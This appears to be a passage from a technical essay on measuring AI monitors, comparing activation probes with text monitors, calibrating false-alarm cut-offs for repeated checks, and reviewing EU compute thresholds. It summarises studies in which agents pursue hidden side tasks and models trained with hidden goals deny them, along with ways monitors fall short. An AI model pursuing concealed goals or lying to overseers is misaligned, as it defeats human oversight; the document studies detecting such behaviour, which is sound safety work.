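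Suppose a user tells an agent to delete either the staging copy or the production copy of a database, and the agent deletes one of them. An evaluator has 400 sessions, 100 for each combination of instruction and deletion. The 200 in which the agent deleted the wrong copy are harmful. A classifier that adds a weight for the instruction to a weight for the deletion can have an AUC no better than chance, because half the sessions are harmful whichever copy the user named, and half are harmful whichever copy the agent deleted. A large language model may represent whether the deletion matches the instruction, and a probe that detects this could have an AUC close to 1. The probe's improvement over the classifier would have a tiny p-value, but the probe would add nothing to a baseline of a person who reads both the instruction and the record of what was deleted.

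The probe could still be worth having, since no company can pay people to read every session. The ceiling only limits what an evaluator may conclude. According to Gao, good performance on held-out data shows that a small classifier can extract the information from the activations. Neither that result nor a gain over a capable text monitor with the same inputs shows that the probe has private information or has found a hidden intention. Claims that a probe needs less data or computing require their own evidence, such as a learning curve or a comparison at equal resources.

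### When the ceiling does not apply

The proof requires O to include everything that went into the activations, such as an agent's system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), its private reasoning and its tool results. If the baseline can't read one of these, the probe may have real additional information, but the gain might come from the missing text and have little to do with internal access. Timing can cause the same problem, because a probe that runs after a tool returns its result has an input that a text monitor scoring the call beforehand lacks.

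The largest recent comparison, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), has this weakness. It gave agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden side task that the user hadn't requested. It compared probes on the agents' activations with language models that read the user's request and the agent's actions so far and scored each step for suspicion. The language models could not read the agent's reasoning or the system prompt that contained the side task. If that prompt was still in the agent's context when the probes ran, the activations could carry traces of it. A text monitor given the same prompt would have found the side task much easier to detect.

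Withholding the prompt is realistic in one respect, because an agent with its own secret goal wouldn't have written it down for the monitor. But such an agent's activations wouldn't contain traces of a written instruction either, so the probe might lose some of its advantage.

The function f also belongs to one particular model, and a monitor may not know which model wrote the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this with models that they or others had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Two of these models gave the same denial of the same goal, which was a lie from one and true from the other. With the reasoning removed, a probe told the two apart with an AUC of 0.995. No text monitor could do this from the transcript alone, because the transcripts had the same structure and differed only in which model had produced them. (A monitor that knew which model it was reading, and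 what that model had been trained to do, could simply look up the answer.)

This is the best evidence that activations can reveal something the visible text does not. It is weaker evidence that a company needs a probe, because a monitor that read the reasoning had already separated the test cases. To get reliable labels for the hidden-goal tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only the lies that a language model had flagged after reading the reasoning and the honest denials it had not flagged.

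Another simple alternative did about as well as the probe. After each denial, the researchers asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". Across eight models with hidden goals, this self-report had a median AUC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. The probe's AUC varied widely. It was above 0.90 for five of the models but only 0.63 for the lowest. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the lowest-scoring model may not have believed it had the goal in that context, in which case its denials weren't lies.

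### What a model's reasoning adds

An agent's reasoning can give a monitor information that even a perfect analysis of its actions would miss, so the ceiling doesn't limit what the monitor can gain by reading both. For example, an agent might delete a log because it misread a path or because it wanted to hide a mistake, and the command would be the same in either case.

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* studies this improvement by comparing monitors that read the reasoning with monitors restricted to actions. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison for models that pass text through the same layers several times. Its monitors that read only the actions, including the final answer, did much worse than those that read only the reasoning. In several examples, a hint in the prompt influenced the answer, and the reasoning mentioned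 the hint but the final answer did not. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens.

Reading a model's reasoning won't always help a monitor. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), the reasoning can be expected to reveal a misaligned action only if the model has to reason to carry it out. An agent can delete a file without planning, but it probably has to work out how to hide a payment among thirty legitimate ones. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) uses mathematics to analyze the gaps between monitors that use actions, reasoning and activations.

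In an audit, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested how much seeing an agent's reasoning changes the way a model labels the agent's steps. Claude Haiku 5.5 had first labelled each step as part of the side task or not from the step alone. When asked again about a sample of steps from SHADE-Arena, one of two test environments, it gave the same label at least 95% of the time. When it was also shown the agent's reasoning, that fell to 90%. A stronger model then judged 40 disputed steps and agreed with the labels made with the reasoning about twice as often as with the original labels. The stronger model was also shown the reasoning, which may have biased the comparison in favour of the labels that used it. On BashArena, the other environment, reasoning made no clear difference.

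More input can also make a limited monitor worse, whereas an unlimited one could ignore whatever it didn't need. When the researchers left the agent's earlier reasoning in the context, the probes' AUC fell by 0.13 to 0.17 on the smallest Nemotron model but changed by less than 0.02 on the largest. A likely reason is that only 5.5% of the transcripts used to train the probes contained reasoning.

### Probes against language-model monitors

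Researchers call a monitor "white-box" if it uses a model's internals and "black-box" if it uses only text. Parrack and colleagues (2025) measured how much internal access improves deception detection and called this gain the "black-to-white performance boost". Hollinsworth and colleagues cite that study among those in which probes did at least as well as black-box monitors, but they also cite findings that internal access didn't help an AI agent audit other models and that probes failed to detect hidden goals.

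In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared probes with language models at recognising conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. Both kinds of monitor had the same text. The researchers trained the probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, using synthetic conversations, and tested them on six outside datasets. They either prompted the language models for a judgment or trained them further on the same synthetic conversations.

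The probes ranked conversations about as well as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using roughly a millionth of the compute. The largest prompted models had higher AUCs. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. A company that already ran the best model on every conversation would save compute by switching to the probe, but would not improve detection.

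However, a probe can improve a language model monitor even if it performs worse than the language model on its own. McKenzie and colleagues found that averaging the two scores on the cases where the probe was least certain could give better results than either monitor alone. This worked even with a 1-billion-parameter model that was worse than the probe, so the two must have made different mistakes. This is consistent with the ceiling because each monitor uses only part of the information in the same text.

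Hollinsworth and colleagues report stronger results for probes. They trained theirs on about 153,000 transcripts labelled for false statements. After each step, they added a question about whether the agent had worked towards a hidden side task, then applied the probe to the agent's activations on the question and answer. The table shows the results on BashArena, where agents do coding and system administration tasks. The true positive rate is the share of steps from the start of the side task onwards that were flagged.

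| Agent | Text monitor | Monitor's AUC | Probe's AUC | Monitor's TPR at 1% FPR | Probe's TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.976 | 0.980 | 35% | 73% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.967 | 0.972 | 51% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.967 | 0.991 | 48% | 92% |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi K3 itself | 0.978 | 0.991 | 76% | 92% |

For Qwen3.5, detection differs by 38 percentage points even though AUC differs by 0.004. The text monitors lacked the reasoning and the system prompt, so the table can't show how much of the detection difference came from internal access. The self-report is a better check because it comes from the same model in the same context. At a 1% FPR, the best probe for each of these agents also caught more than the self-report did, so missing text can't explain the whole advantage. However, the probes had 153,000 labelled examples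 and the self-report had none.

Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that their probes outperformed every text monitor restricted to actions, but their results on SHADE-Arena include exceptions. At a 5% FPR, Claude Haiku 5.5 caught 89% of the side-task steps by Nemotron-3 Ultra, while the best probe caught 79%. At 1%, the same monitor caught nothing, because its provider's safety filters had blocked about 2% of the harmless steps. The researchers counted every blocked step as maximally suspicious, so no cut-off could keep the FPR to 1%. This is a real problem for anyone using the monitor, but it is unrelated to how much information the text contains.

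### Weak, strong and equally expensive baselines

Gao's experiments suggest how much the choice of baseline can matter. On high-stakes inputs, the probe improved detection by 26 points over a simple word-based classifier. For refusal prediction, the gain was 11 points over a baseline that also included forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model. For AgentDojo, the probe added nothing to a baseline that combined similar forecasts with word patterns and information about the agent's tools. Gao warns against comparing the gains across tasks because the tasks differ in other ways. But the high-stakes task comes from McKenzie and colleagues' benchmark, where large language models did better than the probes, so a better text baseline might eliminate most of the 26-point gain.

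The company may not be able to afford a strong baseline. An equal-compute baseline seems fairer, but its size depends on whether the compute budget includes producing the activations.

A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) it reads, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion per token. McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe multiplies each token's activations by two learned vectors. In Llama-3.3-70B, these vectors have 8,192 entries each, so the probe needs about 33,000 operations per token. The 8-billion-parameter model therefore needs nearly 500,000 times as many operations as the probe, which is consistent with their claim of a millionfold saving.

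If the 70-billion-parameter model is already running to answer the user, the probe adds only those 33,000 operations. A text model using the same number of operations could have about 16,000 parameters, so a word-based classifier like Gao's would be a reasonable equal-compute baseline. But a company that had to run the 70-billion-parameter model just to obtain activations would pay for the whole computation. For the same money, it could prompt that model to judge the conversation, which gave a higher AUC than the probe in McKenzie and colleagues' tests.

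The probe's extra detections are therefore well worth the resources they take for a company that runs its own agent model. They are much less worthwhile for a company that monitors an agent it doesn't host, and it can't get them at all unless the agent's provider gives it access to activations.

The methods being compared should also have access to the same labelled data. A company with thousands of labelled sessions can use them to train a text classifier as well as a probe, so comparing a trained probe with a language model that wasn't trained on them partly measures the value of the labels. McKenzie and colleagues addressed this by training some of their language models on the same conversations as the probes. The trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters had a higher AUC than the probes, while the trained Gemma model with 12 billion had a lower one. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples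 from the intended use noticeably improved the probes. With enough such examples, the probes outperformed the best prompted model, which had received none.

### When a cheap or fast signal earns its place

A signal can be worth adding to a monitor even if it doesn't improve accuracy. Gao defines an operator's objective as the benefit from catches minus the costs of false alarms and of running the monitor. A probe's greatest advantage is its lower running cost.

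*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its main measure was an error rate that counted false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The table compares the researchers' selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to classify each request.

| | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
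| Weighted error | 2.64% | 2.04% |
| False alarms on short coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on short, harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed attacks in very long inputs | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |

The probe had a slightly higher weighted error than Flash but cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. These estimates are uncertain enough that the difference in overall error may not be real. The monitors also had different strengths, and a company mostly worried about attacks spread over several turns would have good reason to pay for Flash.

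Whether the saving justifies a loss of accuracy depends on what a catch is worth. Suppose a language-model monitor costs 2 cents a session, or $2,000 for 100,000 sessions, and catches 600 of the 1,000 harmful ones. A probe costs 20 cents in total and catches 570 with the same number of false alarms. Replacing the monitor saves about $2,000 and loses 30 catches, so it makes sense only if a catch is worth less than about $67. In the earlier example, a catch saved 200 minutes of work, which is worth $200 at $60 an hour, so the company should keep the language model. If the language model cost 10 cents a session, the break-even value would rise to $333 and the company should switch.

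The case for the probe is stronger when the company can't afford to run the language model on every session. With $200, the company could have the 2-cent monitor read 10,000 randomly chosen sessions, which would catch about 60 harmful ones, compared with 570 for the probe. The company could also use the probe to choose which sessions the language model reads. In the Gemini study, such a combination cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and had a lower measured error, although the confidence intervals overlapped.

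A fast signal can prevent harm that a slower one would only detect afterwards. Gao measured the delay from capturing a 7-billion-parameter agent's activations as it runs. The delay was too small to detect for a single request and 0.067% for a batch of eight, not counting the probe's own calculation. If the probe prevents a deletion, the company saves 210 minutes of repair work. If a slower monitor raises the alarm after the deletion, starting the repair early might save only 60 minutes. The probe's 570 catches would then save about 2,000 hours, compared with 600 hours for the slower monitor's 600 catches.

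### Testing whether internal access adds detection

To find out whether a probe improves detection, researchers would need to give the text monitor everything that went into the agent's activations, including the system prompt, the reasoning and the tool results. They would train the probe and the text monitor on the same labels and have both score the same sessions at the same point. They would then compare the text monitor alone with the text monitor plus the probe, at a cut-off that fits the alarm budget.

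Researchers should repeat this test with text monitors of increasing strength, from a word-based classifier to the best language model available. If the improvement from adding the probe shrank towards zero, that would suggest the probe had been compensating for weak monitors. If the improvement persisted, that would show the probe was useful alongside every monitor companies can currently buy. It wouldn't disprove the information ceiling, because a better monitor might still find the same information in the text.

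A further comparison could isolate the value of the agent's own internals. The researchers would run the same transcripts through a different model of similar size and train a second probe on that model's activations. If the second probe did just as well, the benefit would come from having a large model process the text, and access to the agent itself would be unnecessary. If the agent's own probe did better, especially on statements that are true when one model makes them and false when another does, access to the agent's internals would itself be improving detection.

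To decide whether to use the probe, the company should also test, on another group of sessions, how much text monitoring would improve if the same money were spent on it instead. This comparison should be made once with the activations counted as free and once with the cost of computing them included. The gains may be small, so the samples would have to be large. If adding the probe changed the verdict on 10% of harmful sessions, detecting a net gain of three percentage points with 80% power would take about 870 harmful sessions.

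## Screening once and monitoring repeatedly

A company can apply a flag once, such as before a deployment launches, or at every step of an agent's work. A flag that works well for a single check may be useless for repeated checks, because each check is another chance of a false alarm.

### How false alarms accumulate

Suppose a monitor checks an agent after each of n steps, with a false positive rate of p per check. If the checks are independent, a harmless session gets through one check without an alarm with probability 1 − p, and through all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

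1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| FPR per check | 1 check | 5 checks | 10 checks | 20 checks | 50 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 92% |
| 1% | 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4.9% |

With one check per session at 5%, the company would wrongly flag 4,950 of its 99,000 harmless sessions. With ten checks, it would wrongly flag about 39,700. A pre-launch check can have the same problem if it consists of many tests and a deployment has to pass them all.

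Checks on the same session are rarely independent. If something in the agent's standing instructions triggers a monitor, it may fire at every step of some sessions and never in others. The chance of at least one false alarm in a session is then still p, the same as for a single check. If false alarms never occur twice in the same session, the chance is n × p. Gao shows that it always lies between p and the smaller of n × p and 1. For ten checks with a 5% false alarm rate each, that range is 5% to 50%, and testing more individual steps won't narrow it unless the evaluator records which steps belong to the same session.

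Checks that overlap heavily can still produce many false alarms. In an engineering simulation, *Output-Only Identification and Spectral Monitoring of Coupled Feedback Networks* (2026) monitored 20 connections over 151 overlapping time windows. A single test would cross the alarm threshold by chance about 1% of the time, but 90% of the runs without any change raised an alarm. Stricter rules reduced this to 10% but missed 18 of 40 real changes.

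Repeated checks also give the monitor more chances to catch harm. Suppose it has a true positive rate of 60% per check and the harm is visible at three steps. If its misses are independent, it catches 94% of harmful sessions, but if it misses for the same reason each time, it catches only 60%. An evaluator therefore has to measure the true and false positive rates on whole sessions.

Even "whole session" can be ambiguous, because an agent may attempt a task several times. In Gao's AgentDojo test, the text-only monitor caught 2 of 38 cases at the 5% budget when each case included ten attempts. When Gao counted only the first attempt and set a new cut-off, the monitor caught 5 of 14. The two sets of cases differ, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole gap. Still, a company should decide what it counts as one case before it sets a budget.

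### How many harmless sessions a cut-off needs

A team could divide its acceptable false-alarm rate among the checks. To keep false alarms to 1% of ten-step sessions, it would set each check's FPR to about 0.1%. This is stricter than necessary if the checks are dependent, and the team may not know in advance how long a session will last.

An easier method is to record the highest score in each harmless session and set the cut-off from those scores. This works because a monitor with a fixed cut-off flags a session exactly when the session's highest score exceeds the cut-off. The method also accounts for any dependence between steps.

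Suppose the evaluator sets the cut-off at the highest score found in m independent harmless sessions. It is too low if more than a share α of future harmless sessions would exceed it. That can happen only if all m sessions fell below the level that a share α of harmless sessions exceed, which has probability (1 − α)ᵐ. For 95% confidence, this must be at most 0.05, so

m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

The evaluator needs 59 harmless sessions for a false positive rate (FPR) limit of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Gao's ST-WebAgentBench test had 23 independent harmless cases, too few even for a 10% limit, which requires 29.

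The minimum of 59 sessions gives a very cautious cut-off. The average FPR is 1 in 60, or 1.7%, although the limit is 5%. Under the equal-spread normal model, a monitor with an AUC of 0.85 would catch about 25% of harmful sessions at that FPR, compared with 43% at 5%. With 372 harmless cases, as in Gao's refusal test, the evaluator can use the twelfth-highest score as the cut-off. This raises the average FPR to 3.2%, and the same monitor would catch 35% of harmful sessions.

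Repeated rows from one task don't count as separate sessions in these totals. The calculation includes one factor of (1 − α) per session because sessions are independent draws, whereas ten steps of one session, or ten attempts at one task, share the same request and tools. In the extreme case where every row from a task has the same score, 60 rows from six tasks count as only six sessions. The chance that the cut-off is too low for a 5% limit is then 0.95⁶, or 74%, but an evaluator who treats all 60 rows as independent would believe it is below 5%.

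### Controlling false alarms over a whole sequence

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested a monitor of this kind. After each step, a second model estimates the probability that the output is safe, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time this probability falls below a fixed cut-off. They set the cut-off in two ways. The first keeps the false alarm rate per sequence within the limit with high probability, as in the calculation above, while the second does so only on average over possible calibration samples. The second method needs as few as 19 harmless sequences for a 5% limit and 99 for a 1% limit, but the false alarm rate for any particular cut-off may exceed the limit.

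Both versions kept false alarms within their limits on mathematical problems and on harmful conversations. They flagged wrong mathematical solutions about halfway through. How many they caught depended mostly on the signal. The monitor caught nearly all harmful responses in one dataset when it used a model trained to spot harmful text as it appears, but fewer than 80% of harmful conversations in another when it used Llama Guard, a general safety classifier. Schirmer and colleagues also tried a signal that needs no separate model, the generating model's own confidence in each word. With false alarms at around 30%, this signal caught about half of the wrong solutions, while a dedicated grading model caught over 90%.

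The same method can limit missed detections instead, which may suit a company that worries more about missing one disaster than about having a long review queue. But keeping misses rare raised the false alarm rate, most of all for the model that made few mistakes.

A monitor can also accumulate evidence over several steps. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, calculate after each step

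M = P(scores so far | failing run) / P(scores so far | successful run)

In successful runs, M averages 1 at each step. A gambler whose money followed M and who quit on reaching 20 would still end with at most 1 on average, so M can reach 20 in at most one successful run in 20. This result, Ville's inequality, means that raising an alarm when M reaches 1/α keeps the false alarm rate at or below α, however long the run lasts. In practice, the probabilities used to compute M are estimates, and in both studies some monitors that relied on the inequality exceeded their false alarm limit. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore recommend setting the cut-off from the highest value M reaches in each successful calibration run.

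They compared methods on HotpotQA, a set of questions that an agent answered using tools, with a false alarm limit of 40%.

| Method | False alarm rate | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm when the estimated chance of success falls below 40% | 60% | 84% |
| Cut-off set from each run's worst score | 12% | 36% |
| Cut-off set from each run's highest M | 31% | 78% |

The first method exceeded the limit because a score that is a reasonable probability at one step doesn't restrict how often the worst score in a whole run falls below 40%. Recalibrating the probabilities didn't solve this. Accumulating evidence worked much better than using the worst score, but few review teams could tolerate a 40% limit, and the advantage might be different at 1%.

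Schirmer and colleagues found that the simple cut-off raised alarms earlier than the accumulated evidence did, while Sadhuka and colleagues found the reverse. The two studies used different agents and scoring models, and Schirmer and colleagues averaged the delay only over the sequences each monitor caught. A monitor that misses difficult cases can look fast on that measure because its average excludes the cases that take longest to recognise.

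### Alarms while the agent is still working

In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured delay in a way that avoids this problem. They trained a small neural network to predict failure from the steps so far, using records of agents' tasks labelled only by whether the task succeeded. An alarm counts only if it comes before the last step. The lead is the share of the run remaining at the first alarm, averaged over all failing runs, with missed runs counted as zero.

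The table shows results for two versions, one trained to predict failure within the next three steps and one trained to predict failure at any later point. Both had a false alarm limit of 10% of successful runs.

| Benchmark | Predicts failure | Actual false alarm rate | Failing runs caught | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (web browsing) | within 3 steps | 7.4% | 51% | 4% |
| | at any point | 9.1% | 66% | 40% |
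| τ²-Bench (customer service) | within 3 steps | 12.3% | 99.7% | 17% |
| | at any point | 10.8% | 88% | 55% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | within 3 steps | 9.5% | 96% | 22% |
| | at any point | 10.9% | 88% | 62% |

On τ²-Bench and TerminalBench, the team has to choose between catching almost every failure late and catching fewer failures with over half of the run left. Detection rates don't show how late the alarms come. A standard method for finding unusual logs caught every failing run on three of the four benchmarks, but with only 4% to 8% of the run left, or roughly one to three steps.

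On τ²-Bench, the false alarm rate exceeded 10% in all 18 combinations of prediction range and training run. This is weaker evidence of a fault than 18 independent results would be, because all 18 used the same split of the data, with 718 successful runs for calibration and another 718 for testing. One unlucky split could explain them all, and the average for each prediction range is within about two standard errors of 10%.

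The test tasks also appeared in the training data, so performance on new tasks is unknown. Huang and colleagues predicted ordinary failure rather than harm, and measured lead as the share of the run remaining after the alarm. If an agent deletes a database at step 3 of 30, an alarm at step 15 has a lead of 50% but comes too late to prevent the deletion. An evaluator should count how many harmful sessions the monitor stops before the harmful action.

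### Adding a second check

Teams often use a cheap screen to select cases for a slower, more accurate check. Suppose the company's screen has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. It flags 900 harmful and 4,950 harmless sessions out of the 100,000. A second check with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 2% on those sessions flags 720 harmful and 99 harmless ones, for a precision of 88%. Together the two checks have a TPR of 72% and an FPR of 0.1%. At ten minutes a session, people would need about 137 hours to review the final flags, compared with 975 hours for everything the screen flagged.

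This result depends on the second check being as accurate on the screen's mistakes as on ordinary sessions. If both tend to err on the same harmless sessions, the second check might wrongly flag 30% of the 4,950 that the screen wrongly flagged. That would leave 1,485 false alarms and reduce precision to 33%. An evaluator who tested the second check on all harmless sessions might not notice, because its overall FPR could still be 2%. That rate means 1,980 false alarms across all 99,000 harmless sessions, and 1,485 of them could be among the screen's 4,950 mistakes. The second check therefore needs to be tested on sessions that the screen has flagged.

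Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic check that replaces users' approval of a coding agent's actions. According to gu-log (2026), a website that relays the company's figures, the false positive rate on 10,000 real tool calls was 8.5% for the first stage and 0.4% for the full pipeline. The second stage therefore removed about 95% of the false alarms. These rates are per call, so at 0.4%, a session with 50 calls would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent.

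People get worse at checking requests when they see too many. Hyrax, a software vendor that also relays Anthropic's figures, reports that human testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check's block rate stayed flat, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic sells the product, and approving an agent's commands differs from reviewing flagged sessions. Still, a company shouldn't assume that its reviewers' TPR will stay at 80% regardless of how many false alarms the screen sends them. If it fell to 40%, the two stages would catch 360 harmful sessions instead of 720.

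### What happens after an alarm

An accurate alarm can do harm if the response to it is poor. Gao cites a study by Vasudev and colleagues in which a monitor that predicted failure with an AUC of 0.94 could still reduce agents' success when its alarms triggered interventions. For example, suppose 800 of 1,000 runs would succeed, and the monitor flags 180 of the 200 failing runs and 80 of the successful ones. If interrupting the flagged runs rescues a fifth of the failing ones but ruins half of the successful ones, the interventions gain 36 successes and lose 40.

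If an alarm ends the session, the monitor can raise at most one false alarm per session. If monitoring restarts after each alarm, a single session can take a reviewer hours, and the share of sessions with any alarm no longer measures the workload. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) proposes limiting the expected number of false alarms per unit of time. The limit must hold even when someone uses the alarms so far to decide when to count. A limit that holds only at dates fixed in advance is weaker, because alarms may come in bursts and managers tend to check the total just after a burst.

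For monitoring with no natural end, *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) instead limits the chance of any false alarm within a moving window, such as the past week. In its simulations, standard corrections for repeated testing either were too cautious or failed to control false alarms.

### Model updates

A company also has to keep checking the monitor itself, because the agent's model may change after launch. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained activation probes on two models, updated the models and applied the unchanged probes. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, reduced the probes' AUC by at least 0.05 in 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, did so in 43% to 54% of cases. The table gives the results by probe, over both kinds of update.

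| What the probe detects | Median change in AUC | Median change in TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information | −0.089 | −6.7 points |
| Harmful requests | −0.024 | −10.0 points |
| High-stakes requests | −0.014 | −11.7 points |
| Requests the model should refuse | −0.005 | −3.3 points |

Personal-information probes lost the most AUC, but high-stakes probes lost the most detections at a 1% FPR. A company that monitored only AUC might therefore have ignored the update that reduced its detections most. The TPR figures are rough, since each test set had at most about 150 negative examples, so a 1% FPR allows only one or two false alarms. They also assume that the company sets a new cut-off after the update. If it kept the old one, its false alarm rate could change too.

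Duan recommends retesting probes after any fine-tuning. In a targeted test, adjusting the new activations to match the old ones repaired all 111 outdated probes that needed repair. The adjustment requires no labels, but the company would still need at least 299 fresh harmless sessions from the updated model to certify the cut-off for a 1% limit.

A company can use a control chart to notice unannounced changes. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) describes this as a plot of a monitoring statistic over time, with an alarm when the statistic first crosses a limit. This is another repeated test, so its false alarms accumulate as well. If the company tests for drift every week at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

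### Choosing measures for each use

| Use | What to count | Suitable measures |
|---|---|---|
| One check before launch | Deployments | TPR, FPR and net benefit at the approval cut-off |
| One check of a finished session | Sessions | TPR within the alarm budget, and precision at the real base rate |
| Checks at every step, stopping at the first alarm | Sessions | Share of harmless sessions with any alarm, and share of harmful sessions stopped before the harm |
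| Checks that continue after an alarm | Alarms over time | False alarms per day, and delay before a real problem raises an alarm |
| Two-stage review | Sessions reaching each stage | TPR and FPR of the second check on the first check's flags, final precision, and reviewers' hours |

An AUC calculated from individual steps isn't suitable for any of the repeated uses, because it gives long sessions more weight and ignores how alarms accumulate. A team comparing candidate signals by AUC should use each session's highest score. A significance test should also count each session once, because steps from the same session aren't independent.

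## Flagging deployments when recorded harms are few

A company with 100,000 agent sessions may have hundreds of harmful ones, enough to measure how well a flag works. A regulator deciding which deployments need extra scrutiny may know of only a few dozen that caused serious harm, and often has to decide before launch. The obvious factors to base a flag on are the amount of computation used to train the model, what the system is for, which tools it can use, how much it does without human approval, and how many people use it.

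### Flags in EU law

The EU's AI Act flags models and uses separately. A general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" under the Act if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators presume this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission can also designate other models and must update the threshold when necessary.

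Developers of models above the threshold must evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain the procedure. A developer should estimate the total compute before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Planned safeguards are not grounds for an exception.

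The other flag is a list of high-risk uses, Annex III, which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces. It covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. The list includes tools that filter job applications, but generally not agents that maintain a shop's databases, even if they have permission to delete data. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a provider can exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but not if the system profiles people. The provider makes this judgement itself, but must document it and register the system.

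The EU AI Act's duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027. In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. According to a summary in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a system's intended purpose determines its classification, even if humans oversee it. Agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose count as one system.

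Some EU laws also base requirements on the number of users. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks.

| Feature | Role in EU law | When it is known | Weakness as a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Threshold for general-purpose models | Before training | Identical for every deployment of a model |
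| Area of use | Annex III list | Before launch | Misses harm in unlisted uses |
| Tool access | Developers should describe expected tool use when they contest the compute presumption | Before launch | Many harmless agents have the same tools |
| Autonomy | A criterion for adding uses to Annex III | Before launch, but it can change | Hard to express as one number |
| Number of users | Threshold for online platforms; extent of use is a criterion for Annex III | Mostly after launch | A small deployment can do great harm |

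Every deployment of a model has the same training compute, so the threshold can't rank them, and its AUC among those deployments is 0.5. The threshold can help a regulator choose which models to examine, but a company needs another signal to choose which of its deployments to restrict.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as an easy way to find models that deserve a closer look. A developer can estimate compute before training, and outsiders can verify it without seeing the model or its data. With a given algorithm, a developer who uses less compute to evade the threshold generally gets a less capable model. The threshold also spares small developers, since Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation for a final training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $7 million. Capability tests are a better guide to risk, but they take more work and come later,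 so they would use these tests in a second stage to decide which safeguards a model needs.

They accept that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. Compute correlates with a model's prediction error, prediction error with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but these correlations are all imperfect. In a simple linear model where each quantity depends only on the one before it, the correlations multiply. If each were 0.8, the correlation between compute and risk would be only 0.8³, or about 0.51.

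Critics doubt that the relationship will last. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Hooker's objection that it is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less training. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that existing thresholds count training compute and attach no duties to inference, the computation a model uses when it runs. A developer can therefore stay below the threshold by, for example, fine-tuning a smaller model or giving a model more computation for each answer.

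*Small models, big threats* (2026) describes models below the EU threshold that people have exploited, or could exploit, to cause harm. These examples show that the threshold misses some dangerous models, but not what share it misses. To estimate the threshold's true positive rate, researchers would have to count the dangerous models both above and below it.

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds no consensus in this literature, and some of the disagreement is about the purpose of a threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) opposes using compute to make high-stakes decisions directly, but approves of the Act because it mostly uses compute to decide which models need assessment. *Beyond Training* also accepts compute as an initial screen at the training stage. The objections therefore apply more strongly to using compute as the only test than to using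 it as an initial screen.

Later tests still cannot catch dangerous models that the first filter excludes. If 30% of dangerous models fall below the threshold, even perfect capability tests on the rest will catch only 70%, unless the Commission designates some of the models below it. A lower threshold would miss fewer dangerous models but give regulators more models to assess. Under a fixed threshold, the number to assess also grows as training compute increases. Heim and Koessler report that training compute grew about fourfold a year from 2010. At that rate, the largest training run grows tenfold in about 20 months.

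### Harms without a denominator

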